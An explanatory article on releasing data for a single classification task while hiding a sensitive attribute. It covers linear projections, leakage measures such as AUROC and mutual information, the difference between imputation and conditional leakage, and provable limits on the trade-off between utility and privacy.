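# Releasing data for one classifier while hiding sensitive attributes: projections, noise and their trade-offs

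## The setting: sharing data for one purpose

Task-specific data release is the problem, within privacy-preserving machine learning, of sharing data so that a recipient can predict one agreed label from it but nobody can predict a private one. The data owner replaces each original record, x, with a transformed record, the release z. Al, Wan and Kung (2017), in *Ratio Utility and Cost Analysis for Privacy Preserving Subspace Projection*, state two requirements for the transform. A classifier should predict the agreed label (the task label, y) about as well from the releases as from the originals. Any classifier that predicts the private label (the sensitive attribute, s) from the releases should do poorly, ideally no better than guessing.

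Motion data from phones are a typical case. An activity-tracking service needs accelerometer and gyroscope readings to tell walking from jogging or climbing stairs. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2018), in *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization*, recorded 24 people who each carried an iPhone in a front trouser pocket. A neural network recognised the activity from the raw readings with an F1 score of 92.5% (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 100% is perfect). Although the readings contained no names, a similar network trained to identify the wearer by their movements was right in 96.2% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing. Motion data can reveal other private facts too, and *CFD-HAR* (2026) gives the example of data collected to detect walking that also show whether the wearer is smoking.

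### Owner, recipient and attacker

| Party | Holds | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Original records x, with labels for y and s | A release that serves y and hides s |
| Honest recipient | Releases z, with y for the training records | Good predictions of y |
| Attacker | Releases z, with s for some of them; perhaps also y and the transform | Predictions of s for everyone else |

The division of roles follows *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies hospitals that share chest X-ray data. The attacker can be a curious recipient. A hospital in a joint study knows its own patients' medical histories, so it can train a classifier on their released data and apply it to the other hospitals' patients, even without knowing how the owner transformed the data.

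An attacker who knows the transform has a second way to get labelled examples in the format of the release. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who holds labelled scans from elsewhere and can run them through the same public software as the owner. Secrecy is a weak defence in any case, since an owner who installs the transform on every user's phone can hardly keep it secret. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also counts knowledge of the anonymisation process among the things an attacker may use.

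The measured protection depends heavily on how the attacker trains. Malekzadeh and colleagues lowered the sampling rate of their motion data from 50 to 5 readings a second. A classifier trained on the original data then identified the wearer correctly in only 13.5% of cases, but one trained on the downsampled data did so in over 60%. The paper's main result, identification below 7% after a neural-network transform, comes from an attacker trained only on raw data, so it doesn't show how well an attacker retrained on the transformed data would do.

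### Why deleting a column is not enough

Deleting the sensitive column does not reliably hide the attribute, because other columns correlate with it. Al and colleagues in effect tested this on US census records, with the data balanced so that guessing would give 50% accuracy for gender and 33% for three categories of marital status. A classifier reached 75.6% for gender and 81.8% for marital status. It would have scored close to 100% if those two columns had been among its inputs, so it was evidently predicting them from the rest of the record.

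In sensor data, a sensitive attribute often has no column of its own that could be deleted. Malekzadeh and colleagues compared three walkers and found that the heavier the person, the longer the interval between peaks in the acceleration signal. The signal doesn't record body weight directly, but the rhythm of the steps gives an indication of it. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences* (2018), a classifier predicted gender from raw phone motion data with more than 90% accuracy.

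### Three neighbouring aims

Encryption protects a record from everyone who lacks the key. In this setting, the recipient needs the key to work with the content, and the recipient may be the attacker. Encrypting the transfer is sensible, but it does not limit what the recipient can infer from the full decrypted record.

Anonymisation requires more than hiding an attribute. The EDPB draft sets three criteria: no record is unique in its combination of values, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. A transform that hides one attribute addresses part of the third criterion. The other two can fail independently, as Bajar and colleagues found when they compared five models that turn brain scans into vectors. On a data set of 150 people, an attacker using vectors from the AnatCL model could match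 a scan to another scan of the same person 92% of the time, but could predict the person's sex with only 68% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two sexes). With vectors from another model, Brain-MRI-SSL, the figures were 58% for matching and 91% for sex.

A third aim is to hide whether a person's record was in a data set. Differential privacy, a method based on random noise, is designed to do this. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed the linear traces of sex, race and age from chest X-ray data, then attacked classifiers trained on the result to tell which patients had been in the training set. They scored the attack by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member; 0.5 means no information. The AUROC for their most exposed classifier was 0.907 before the removal and 0.913 after. The removal was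 incomplete, since a nonlinear classifier could still predict sex almost perfectly. But they found that patients whose demographics were easier to predict were no easier to detect as members.

### The linear algebra in two features

Most methods in this field are linear, and a small example is enough to introduce the tools. A record is a vector, a list of M numbers. The example has four invented records with M = 2, where x₁ is a phone's average acceleration and x₂ is its average rotation, both in arbitrary units. The task label y is 1 for jogging and 0 for walking. The sensitive attribute s is 1 if the person carrying the phone is heavy and 0 if they are light.

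| Record | y | s | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Jogging adds (4, 2) to a record and a heavy wearer adds (2, 4).

The *mean* μ averages each feature separately, which gives (4, 4). The *covariance matrix* Σ describes the spread around the mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature (the average squared deviation), and the entries off the diagonal hold the average product of the two deviations. The deviations here are (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), so each variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 and the covariance is (9 − 1 − 1 + 9)/4 = 4:

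Σ = [5 4; 4 5], with the semicolon separating the rows.

A *projection* replaces the record with one or more weighted sums of its features. For two features, one sum is z = wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With K sums, the weights form an M × K matrix W and the release is z = Wᵀx. Deleting a feature is also a projection. The weights (1, 0) drop x₂, the feature that body weight affects more, and leave the values 1, 5, 3, 7. A threshold at 4 still separates walking from jogging, but the release still depends on body weight, averaging 5 for heavy wearers and 3 for light ones. The weights (2, −1) remove this difference, because body weight adds 2·2 − 1·4 = 0 to the sum. Jogging adds 2·4 − 1·2 = 6, so the release is 1 for every walker and 7 for every jogger.

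*Between-class* and *within-class* spread put a number on this difference. For classes c with N_c records and mean μ_c, the two scatter matrices are

S_B = Σ_c N_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ and S_W = Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (x_i − μ_c)(x_i − μ_c)ᵀ,

where Σ with a subscript is a sum. Together they make up the total scatter, which is the covariance matrix times the number of records. Take x₁ alone, with overall mean 4. The two activities have means 2 and 6, so the between-class spread for activity is 2·(2 − 4)² + 2·(6 − 4)² = 16, and the remaining 4 of the total of 20 is within-class. For body weight the class means are 3 and 5, and the split is 4 between and 16 within. For the sum 2x₁ − x₂ the between-class spread is 36 for activity and 0 for body weight. An owner wants the first of these numbers large and the second small.

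An *eigenvector* v of a matrix Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so Σv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Here Σ(1, 1)ᵀ = (9, 9)ᵀ and Σ(1, −1)ᵀ = (1, −1)ᵀ, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances of the data along its eigenvectors. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to compress data, keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Here it would keep x₁ + x₂, which is 8 for both the light jogger and the heavy walker. The direction with the most variance is therefore a poor choice for the task, and it does not hide body weight either.

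*Whitening* applies Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ) to the data, which makes the covariance matrix the identity, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation. In the example, it shrinks the data by a factor of √9 = 3 along (1, 1) and leaves the other direction unchanged. The four records become (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The first coordinate now depends only on activity and the second only on body weight, so the owner can drop the second. The remaining coordinate is 2x₁ − x₂ again, shifted and rescaled.

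The example is easier to handle than real data in two ways. The two labels are unrelated, because half the joggers and half the walkers are heavy, and nothing besides these labels makes the records vary.

### Who needs which labels

Choosing the weights (2, −1) required knowing both y and s for the sample records. The projections of Al and colleagues also use both labels. He and colleagues study erasers, which remove particular directions from a vector and leave the rest. All of these erasers need s, and some need y and s for the same records. An owner who never recorded the sensitive attribute needs labelled data from another source to fit such a transform. Phone users are normally in this position, because no single user has labelled data about other people. Malekzadeh and colleagues propose training the transform on a public data set and then running it on new users' devices.

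The recipient may use the released data for training or for prediction. For training, the owner releases many transformed records with their task labels y, and the recipient fits a classifier to them. For prediction, the recipient already has a classifier and receives new transformed records without y, which the classifier must predict. Both releases must use the same transform, or the classifier will not work on the new records. A release for training gives the attacker more information, because y may itself be a clue to s.

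### From perturbed tables to shared embeddings

The idea grew out of data mining in the 2000s. According to Al and colleagues, researchers first proposed adding random noise to the values in a table. Others then showed that an attacker can use the spectral properties of the noise and the data to reconstruct much of what the noise was meant to hide. Researchers later proposed multiplying each record by a random matrix that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in. Neither technique takes into account what the recipient wants to predict.

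In the 2010s, S.Y. Kung, an electrical engineer at Princeton, developed "compressive privacy", in which the intended use of the data determines how they are compressed. The abstract of *Collaborative PCA/DCA learning methods for compressive privacy* (2017) argues that data owners should control what they upload and not rely on the server to protect it. They should compress the data first, so that what reaches the network is "useful only for the intended utility". PCA is the wrong method for this because, of all linear methods, it allows the most accurate reconstruction of the original data. Kung instead proposed discriminant component analysis (DCA), which uses the task labels to find directions that separate the classes. With L classes, there are at most L − 1 such directions. The activity data that Al and colleagues used have 561 features but only six activities, so DCA needs at most five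 directions. From the full records, a classifier recognised the activity with 93.0% accuracy, but could also identify the person, out of 21, with 62.6% accuracy.

Today the record is often an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that a large pretrained model computes from an image or a text. Hospitals have begun to share embeddings instead of images. He and colleagues give the practical reasons that embeddings take less storage and bandwidth and that the recipient needs only a small classifier on top. An embedding may seem safe to share because its numbers look meaningless to a human reader.

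Embeddings of medical images can reveal a patient's sex, age and race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a plain logistic regression to the embeddings of a model trained on chest X-rays without any demographic labels. On 480 X-rays, the regression identified female patients with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three experienced radiologists viewing the same images did only marginally better than guessing on race. Askari and Golnari repeated the test with three other models on 15,000 patients and obtained 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. The training data of the highest-scoring model included the same X-ray collection, so its scores are probably too high.

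Embeddings can also expose medical history. Using raw embeddings of X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, He and colleagues identified patients with a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment, with an AUROC of 0.934. Part of that score reflects the diagnosis, since most of the patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung. Disease seems to explain less of the signal for sex and race. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit that runs many detection methods on the same embeddings, still found demographic signals among patients with matching diagnoses. Its methods agreed only moderately. In one large X-ray collection, an average of 3.6 out of 10 methods detected sex, leaving out three that flag everything.

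## Measuring what a release keeps and what it leaks

The same measures can be used for utility, when applied to predictions of y, and for leakage, when applied to predictions of s. A weak test classifier makes both look lower than they are. Underestimating leakage is more serious than being too pessimistic about the task, because the owner may release data that a better attacker can exploit.

### Accuracy when one class is rare

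Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and it means little without the chance level for comparison. Suppose the owner wants to hide a condition that 100 of 1,000 patients have. An attacker who ignores the release and answers "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time. Another attacker uses the release and flags 80 of the 100 patients with the condition and 180 of the 900 without it. These flags are informative, because 31% of the flagged patients have the condition, compared with 3% of the rest. Yet this attacker misses 20 patients with the condition and wrongly flags 180 without it, so the accuracy is only 80%.

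Accuracy is also an average over everyone, so a release can look safe even when an attack exposes a few people. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, cites an attack on Netflix data that re-identified 2 of 50 people with high confidence. Francis therefore lets the attacker attach a confidence score to each guess and skip the doubtful ones. The measure combines precision, the share of guesses that are right, with recall, which here means the share of people for whom the attacker makes a guess. In an experiment on moderately anonymised data, this measure and a stronger baseline together changed the verdict from "safe" to "at risk" for over 25% of the attacks.

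### AUROC and inference advantage

AUROC does not depend on how rare the attribute is, because it always compares one person who has it with one who does not. If the attacker gives each release a score r(z), then

AUROC = P(r(z₁) > r(z₀)) + ½ P(r(z₁) = r(z₀)),

where z₁ comes from a random person with s = 1 and z₀ from a random person with s = 0. For the attacker who flags patients, the patient with the condition has a flag and the other has none in 0.8 · 0.8 = 64% of pairs. Another 32% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.80.

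A release can leak the sensitive attribute even when an attacker's score has an AUROC of 0.5, because a different score may do better. If z is 0 or 10 with equal probability for people with s = 1, and 5 for everyone else, ranking people by z gives 0.5, but ranking them by their distance from 5 gives 1. AUROC can also be low when the attacker is certain about a few people. An attacker who recognises 2% of the people with the attribute, and gives everyone else the same lower score, has an AUROC of 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.5 = 0.51.

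Inference advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, for the best attacker in some set. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, define it as

Adv = max over h of |P(h(z) = 1 given s = 1) − P(h(z) = 1 given s = 0)|,

where each h is an attacker who answers 0 or 1. The flags above have an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and answering "no" for everyone has an advantage of 0. An attacker who always recovers s has an advantage of 1. For a single yes-or-no attacker who does better than chance, the AUROC is simply (1 + Adv)/2.

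Taking the maximum over all possible attackers makes this definition strong but hard to measure. An experiment can only try some attackers, so it gives a lower bound on the maximum advantage. Even the maximum over all linear attackers puts no upper limit on the advantage of nonlinear ones.

### Gain over the best blind guess

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, measure how much the release multiplies the attacker's chance of being right:

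gain = log₂ [P(best guess of s from z is right) / P(best guess of s without z is right)].

The same formula with y in place of s measures utility, so utility and leakage are on the same scale. The owner still needs the privacy price to decide how much utility to give up for less leakage.

Raising the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 75% is a gain of 0.58. Raising it from 90% to 95% is a gain of only 0.08, although this also halves the attacker's mistakes. With a rare attribute, the gain can be zero even when the release is informative. In the example, 69% of the flagged patients do not have the condition, so the best guess is still "no" for every patient.

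### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about s from seeing z:

I(z; s) = H(s) − H(s given z), with H(s) = −Σ p log₂ p over the values of s.

The mutual information between z and s is zero only if they are independent, in which case no attacker, however powerful, can learn anything about s from z alone. In the example, the flags reduce uncertainty about the condition from 0.469 to 0.364 bits, so they contain 0.105 bits of information about it.

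| Measure | Answering "no" for everyone | Flagging 260 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Inference advantage | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gain over the best blind guess | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information with s | 0 bits | 0.105 bits |

This calculation was easy because a flag has only two values. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions and practically never repeats, so the owner cannot count how often each value occurs with s = 1. The usual solution is to train a classifier that outputs probabilities for s given z. Zhao and colleagues show that the lowest cross-entropy loss any classifier can reach equals H(s given z). A real classifier will normally have a higher loss on new data, so subtracting its loss from H(s) will normally underestimate the leakage. This estimate of mutual information therefore depends on the choice of attacker, as accuracy does.

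The information that a release contains about the entire record is even harder to estimate, and it can be hundreds of bits. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that if a method computes a lower bound from N samples and guarantees it with high confidence for every possible distribution, the bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). With 10,000 records this is about 34 bits, even if the true value is 500. This is because an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not occurring in the sample, and such unseen events can change the true value greatly. The limit doesn't matter for a binary attribute, where the mutual information is at most one bit.

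Converting bits into a guarantee about an attacker's error rate also loses precision. Zhao and colleagues prove that an attacker with no other information about s must be wrong with probability at least H/(2 log₂(6/H)), where H is the uncertainty about s that remains given z. If a release reveals nothing about a balanced attribute, H is 1 and the formula guarantees an error rate of only 19%, although the true rate is 50%.

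### Imputation and conditional leakage

He et al. distinguish two sources of a correct guess of the sensitive attribute s. *Imputation* uses only the association between s and the task label y, while *conditional leakage* is what the release reveals about s among people with the same y.

Suppose that y = 1 for 70 of 100 people with s = 1 and for 30 of 100 people with s = 0. The association is a = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An attacker who sees only y can rank everyone with y = 1 above everyone with y = 0. Pairing each person with s = 1 with each person with s = 0 gives 100 · 100 = 10,000 pairs. The attacker ranks 70 · 70 = 4,900 of them correctly and 30 · 30 = 900 wrongly, and the other 4,200 are ties. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC is (4,900 + 2,100)/10,000 = 0.7.

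In general, the label alone gives 0.5 + |a|/2, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. The other measures rise too. Without seeing the release, this attacker has an accuracy of 70%, an inference advantage of 0.4, a gain of 0.49 and 0.12 bits of mutual information.

*Conditional AUROC* removes imputation by comparing only people with the same task label:

AUROC_cond = v₀ · AUROC(s among y = 0) + v₁ · AUROC(s among y = 1).

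The weights v₀ and v₁ are the shares of same-label pairs with y = 0 and y = 1. The example has 2,100 such pairs for each label (30 · 70 for y = 0 and 70 · 30 for y = 1), so both weights are ½. The label-only attacker gives everyone with the same label the same score, so every same-label pair is a tie and the conditional AUROC is 0.5. Stadler and colleagues correct their gain in the same way, by comparing the best guess from z and y with the best guess from y alone.

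He and colleagues prove that if z reveals nothing about s beyond what y reveals, no score computed from z can have an AUROC above the ceiling, even if the attacker also knows y. An AUROC above 0.7 in the example would therefore prove conditional leakage, but a lower one would not rule it out. Same-label pairs are only 42% of all pairs here, and can never be more than 1 − |a|, so an attacker may do well on them and badly on the rest. This happened in He and colleagues' chest radiograph study, where an attack stayed below the ceiling despite conditional leakage.

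A conditional AUROC of 0.5 may only mean that the attacker was weak. The metric also averages over labels, so it can obscure leakage in a single label. If one label accounts for 5% of the same-label pairs and the attacker reaches 0.9 there but 0.5 elsewhere, the result is 0.52. He et al. therefore recommend also reporting the AUROC for each label.

### Why neither measure bounds the other

The label-only attacker has an ordinary AUROC of 0.7 and a conditional AUROC of 0.5. The conditional AUROC can also exceed the ordinary one, and by a larger margin. Let y and s be independent fair coin flips, and let the release be z = y XOR s, which is 1 if y and s differ and 0 otherwise.

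| y | s | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Whether s is 0 or 1, z is 1 half the time, so z alone gives no information about s. The AUROC is 0.5 for every possible score, and the mutual information is zero. But someone who also knows y can determine s exactly, because s equals z when y = 0 and 1 − z when y = 1, so the conditional AUROC is 1.

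No owner would choose this release, because z alone reveals nothing about y either. But the example matters when data is released for training, because the recipient then gets y along with z. An audit that gives its test attacker only z would pass a release from which the recipient could use z and y together to work out s for every person.

### How much published attacks add to imputation

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked how much of the success of published attacks on trained models was due to imputation. In these attacks, the attacker knows a person's record except for s, fills in each possible value of s and observes how the model responds. Imputation here means predicting s from the known part of the record without using the model, which is broader than guessing s from y.

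Jayaraman and Evans built two data sets. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the task is to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has 1,676,013 US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each data set and compared how accurately different methods guessed a hidden attribute.

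| Method | Gender, Census19 | Race, Census19 | Gender, Texas-100X | Ethnicity, Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Attack by Yeom and colleagues (2018) | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Attack by Mehnaz and colleagues (2022) | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Imputation combined with the model's confidence | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

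The two published attacks beat imputation in one of eight comparisons, and in six they did worse than always guessing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans's own combined method improved on imputation by one to five points.

The results changed when they measured precision and gave the attacker less background data. Each method selected the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic, in a population that is 28% Hispanic. Imputation was right for 62% of its choices when it had 5,000 known records to learn from, 39% with 500, and 24% with 50, which is worse than choosing at random. Combining imputation with a new attack that reads the activity of individual neurons inside the model raised these figures to 64%, 51% and 50%. The model therefore added little for an attacker who already had many records, but it could largely make up for a lack of them.

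Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed patients from the Texas training data, about 39 per run, and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, so the model was revealing more about the population than about the people in its training data.

Weak baselines have inflated other results. Francis describes a 2014 attack on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack's precision was 22% better than guessing from the overall distribution of the attribute, but only 3% better than that of the same attack on patients outside the training data. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) avoids this error by comparing its attack on synthetic data with a baseline trained on separate data.

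*SoK* (2026), which studies synthetic tables, extends the finding of Jayaraman and Evans from models to released data. One of the attacks it tests is essentially a standard tool for filling in missing values, trained on the released table. This should not reassure an owner who releases one transformed record per person. In the attacks on models, the attacker has to try out values of s, whereas a released embedding comes from the person's actual record and can contain direct evidence of s. The conditional leakage that He and colleagues measured shows that it sometimes does.

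### Whether imputation counts as harm

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), an open letter by ten privacy researchers about the US census, makes the best-known case against counting imputation as a privacy violation. Its example is Mr. S, a smoker. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, because the inference would be the same if he had never taken part in one. The researchers write that counting it as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

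Ignoring the baseline can also lead a data owner to withhold useful data for no good reason. Francis gives the example of an attacker who guesses the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy, only because 98% of them are men. This looks like a serious breach if the owner compares it with a chance level of 50%.

One reason to count imputation as leakage is that, as Jayaraman and Evans point out, someone harmed by a correct inference does not care whether it came from their own record or from a population pattern. If it came from a pattern, withholding their record would not have protected them. The link between smoking and cancer is public knowledge, but many patterns are not, and a release that reveals one lets attackers make inferences they could not make before.

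Stadler and colleagues add that people may not realise what a task label reveals about them. In a set of face images, the label "attractive" correlates with the label "male" at −0.31, so a person who agrees to share the first also reveals something about the second. They found that this slightly improved an attacker's guesses of gender, and they argue that providers should check for such links and tell users about them.

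Researchers also disagree about how well imputation works in practice. An attacker's background data may be out of date or come from a different population. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) found that imputation from such data did worse than attacks on the model for highly vulnerable groups. With ideal data, imputation did about as well as the attacks in two of the three groups tested. Subtracting a baseline that assumes ideal data may therefore understate what a real attacker gains.

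The open letter is convincing about population statistics, but in a task-specific release the owner supplies the fact that makes the inference possible. Mr. S's risk becomes known only when someone learns that he smokes, and the owner hands over that kind of fact by releasing y or the means to predict it. Imputation therefore matters when the owner decides whether to agree to the task. Once the owner has agreed, conditional leakage is the better measure for comparing transforms, because it excludes what the recipient could infer from a correct task label anyway.

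## What no transform can hide

If the task label y and the sensitive attribute s are associated, a release that hides s completely cannot also allow perfect prediction of y. The owner can calculate the minimum loss from a table of label counts before fitting any transform. A second limit applies whether or not y and s are associated, if the owner wants to hide everything except y.

### The cost of hiding one attribute

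Take the earlier example with a = 0.4, where y = 1 for 70 of 100 people with s = 1 and for 30 of 100 people with s = 0. Suppose that the release z is independent of s. A classifier that predicts y from z must then answer "1" equally often in both groups, say for a share r of each. Among people with s = 1 the true share is 0.7, so the classifier is wrong about at least |0.7 − r| of them. Among people with s = 0 it is wrong about at least |r − 0.3|. Whatever r is, the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. In general,

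e₀ + e₁ ≥ |a|,

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates among people with s = 0 and s = 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for classifiers that must treat two groups alike. It follows that at least one group has an error rate of |a|/2 or more, which is 20% in the example.

The overall error rate can be much lower if one group is small, because its minimum is |a| times the smaller group's share of the population. Suppose people with s = 1 make up 10% of the population. A classifier that answers "1" for 30% of each group could be right about everyone with s = 0 and wrong about 40% of those with s = 1. Its overall error would be 4%, and an owner who checked only the overall accuracy would not notice that all the errors were about people with s = 1.

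The label counts that Zhao and colleagues give for their two data sets, one of US census records and one of face images, lead to these minimum sums:

| Task label | Sensitive attribute | Share with y = 1 if s = 0 | Share with y = 1 if s = 1 | Minimum of e₀ + e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Gender | 31.2% | 11.4% | 0.20 |
| Income over $50,000 | Age over 35 | 12.1% | 35.4% | 0.23 |
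| Income over $50,000 | Education | 17.2% | 33.9% | 0.17 |
| Gender | Non-white | 45.7% | 49.3% | 0.04 |
| Gender | Age over 35 | 54.4% | 36.0% | 0.18 |

### When some leakage remains

Few transforms make z exactly independent of s. The bound extends to imperfect ones because any classifier for y can also serve as an attacker on s. If it answers "1" more often in one group than in the other, the difference is its inference advantage, which cannot exceed the advantage of the best attacker, Adv. Therefore

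e₀ + e₁ ≥ |a| − Adv.

With a = 0.4, an owner who tolerates an advantage of 0.1 still faces group errors that add up to at least 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues derived a different bound, from the Jensen-Shannon distance. To define it for two distributions, toss a fair coin to choose one of them and draw a value from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence D is the mutual information between the value and the coin, and the distance d is √D. For labels that are 1 with probability 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other, D is 0.119 and d is 0.345. The proof has three steps, in which ŷ is the prediction and the subscripts stand for the two groups:

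1. Like any distance, d obeys the triangle inequality. Going from the true labels of one group to those of the other by way of the predictions gives d(y₀, y₁) ≤ d(y₀, ŷ₀) + d(ŷ₀, ŷ₁) + d(ŷ₁, y₁).
2. True and predicted labels can differ in distribution only if some predictions are wrong. The first and last terms are therefore at most √e₀ and √e₁.
3. The classifier sees only z, and processing z cannot make the groups easier to tell apart. The middle term is therefore at most d(z₀, z₁), which is at most √Adv.

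Since √e₀ + √e₁ is at most √(2(e₀ + e₁)), the result is

e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (d(y₀, y₁) − √Adv)², provided that √Adv ≤ d(y₀, y₁).

For a = 0.4 and perfect hiding, the Jensen-Shannon bound gives a minimum of 0.06, while the simple bound gives 0.4. With an advantage of 0.05, the minimums are 0.007 and 0.35. When both labels are binary, the simple bound is always at least as strong because D never exceeds |a|, so the owner can skip the Jensen-Shannon version.

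In experiments the task error is usually well above either bound, because even untransformed real records do not predict y perfectly. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income from census records while a second network tried to recover gender from its features, and they varied the weight that training placed on defeating the second network. Without such training, the error rates for men and women summed to 0.275, and their rates of positive predictions differed by 0.189. At a weight of 5, the difference fell to 0.032 while the summed error rose only to 0.295. At a weight of 50, the difference was almost the same, at 0.028, but the summed error reached 0.360. The simple bound calculated from these differences was about 0.17 at both weights, so most of the extra error at a weight of 50 was due to the training method and was not mathematically necessary.

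Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods, with ten runs each, and none had both the lowest task error and the strongest protection. But some of the trade-offs were small. When one of the adversarial methods hid age, the attacker's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, while the accuracy for income fell only from 84.7% to 84.5%. This is consistent with the bound, which permits an overall error as low as 10.6% even with perfect hiding. It does not prove that age was well hidden, however. The attacker may have been weak, since always answering "over 35" would be right for 54.6% of the full data set.

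### How much of the task can survive

A minimum error does not tell the owner what the best release looks like. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, answer this for the case where the record determines both labels exactly. The most information about y that a release independent of s can keep is

H(y) − |a| · H(s).

In the example both labels are balanced, so H(y) and H(s) are 1 bit each and the maximum is 0.6 bits. A release with three possible values reaches it:

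| Release | s = 0, y = 0 | s = 0, y = 1 | s = 1, y = 0 | s = 1, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| "Unclear" | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Each group has 30 people with "no", 30 with "yes" and 40 with "unclear", so z alone gives no information about s. The recipient knows y for 60% of people and must guess for the rest. But anyone who also learns the true y of an "unclear" person knows s for certain, because y equals s throughout that row. Removing all information about s from z has therefore created conditional leakage. He and colleagues prove that a similar conflict arises for linear methods.

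At the other extreme, the owner keeps all information about y. The release must then leak at least as much about s as y itself does, which is 0.12 bits here. Zhao, Dan and colleagues show that the owner can also reach every point on the straight line between the two extremes, by choosing at random which of the two releases to use for each person. This yields a test for any other release. If

I(z; s) / I(y; s) + H(y given z) / (|a| · H(s)) > 1,

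a better release exists. For example, a transform that keeps 0.7 bits about y and leaks 0.06 bits about s scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. At the same leakage, mixing the two extreme releases would keep 0.8 bits. The test is unreliable in this form when the labels are noisy, because H(y given z) then includes uncertainty that no transform could remove.

For numerical labels, the correlation ρ between y and s takes the place of a. If z does not help to predict s under squared error, it can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance of y. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, z must leave at least a quarter of the variance of y unexplained.

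Records often give only probabilities for y and s. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, give a condition for data with finitely many possible records, under which some release is independent of s and still informative about y. The idea is to find a change in the mix of records that alters the share of people with y = 1 but not the share with s = 1. Consider three types of record:

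| Type | P(s = 1) | P(y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If A and C are equally common, the owner can hide s by releasing only whether a record is type B. The probability that s = 1 is 0.5 either way, but the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 for type B and 0.2 for the others. With only types A and C, no useful release could be independent of s, because any information about the type would also reveal something about s.

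### Hiding everything except the task

Some researchers wanted to go beyond hiding one attribute and release data that supports the task but reveals nothing else. This goal is called least-privilege learning, after the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Stadler and colleagues defined the goal precisely and proved that it conflicts with usefulness.

They start from imputation, which no useful release can prevent, and call the accuracy of the best guess of s from y alone the *fundamental leakage*. It is 70% in the example. A release satisfies their least-privilege condition with parameter γ if, for every attribute s,

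P(best guess of s from z and y is right) / P(best guess of s from y is right) ≤ 2^γ.

"Every attribute" means anything that depends on the record and its label, including attributes that nobody has named or recorded. The theorem also assumes that every task label has a positive probability for every record. Stadler and colleagues consider this realistic for subjective labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", on which annotators may disagree. Under this assumption, any release that satisfies the condition with parameter γ has a utility of at most γ, where utility is either the gain over the best blind guess of y or the mutual information between z and y.

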